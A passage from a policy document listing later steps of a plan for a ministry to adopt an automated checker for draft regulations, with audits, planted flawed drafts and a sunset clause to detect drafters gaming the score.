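| 3. Give drafters advice on faults in the text, such as dead references and contradictions | Evidence that such checks find real errors and that ministries act on voluntary advice |
| 4. Time drafters as they try to raise each part of the score without improving the rule, and give the easy parts less weight | Evidence from theory and the Kenyan experiment |
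| 5. Send reviewers some of the drafts that pass, including planted flawed ones | Evidence that reviewers miss errors, but judgement that this will help |
| 6. After a year, have experts read 30 passing drafts and some failures, and investigate if fewer than 24 of the 30 are sound | Evidence that a second measure exposes inflated scores, but the threshold depends on how many errors the ministry will accept |
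| 7. Require a pass only for faults that drafters have really been fixing, with appeals and an outside owner | Judgement |
| 8. End the permission after two years unless a new audit supports it, and track what the adopted rules do | Judgement |

The first step is urgent because drafts written without the checker in mind become scarce once drafters have the tool. If the ministry can fund only two of the eight steps, it should choose the first and the sixth. Together they would take about 480 hours of expert reading, plus whatever the ministry spends on the rejected drafts, and would show whether gaming is serious enough to justify funding the rest.
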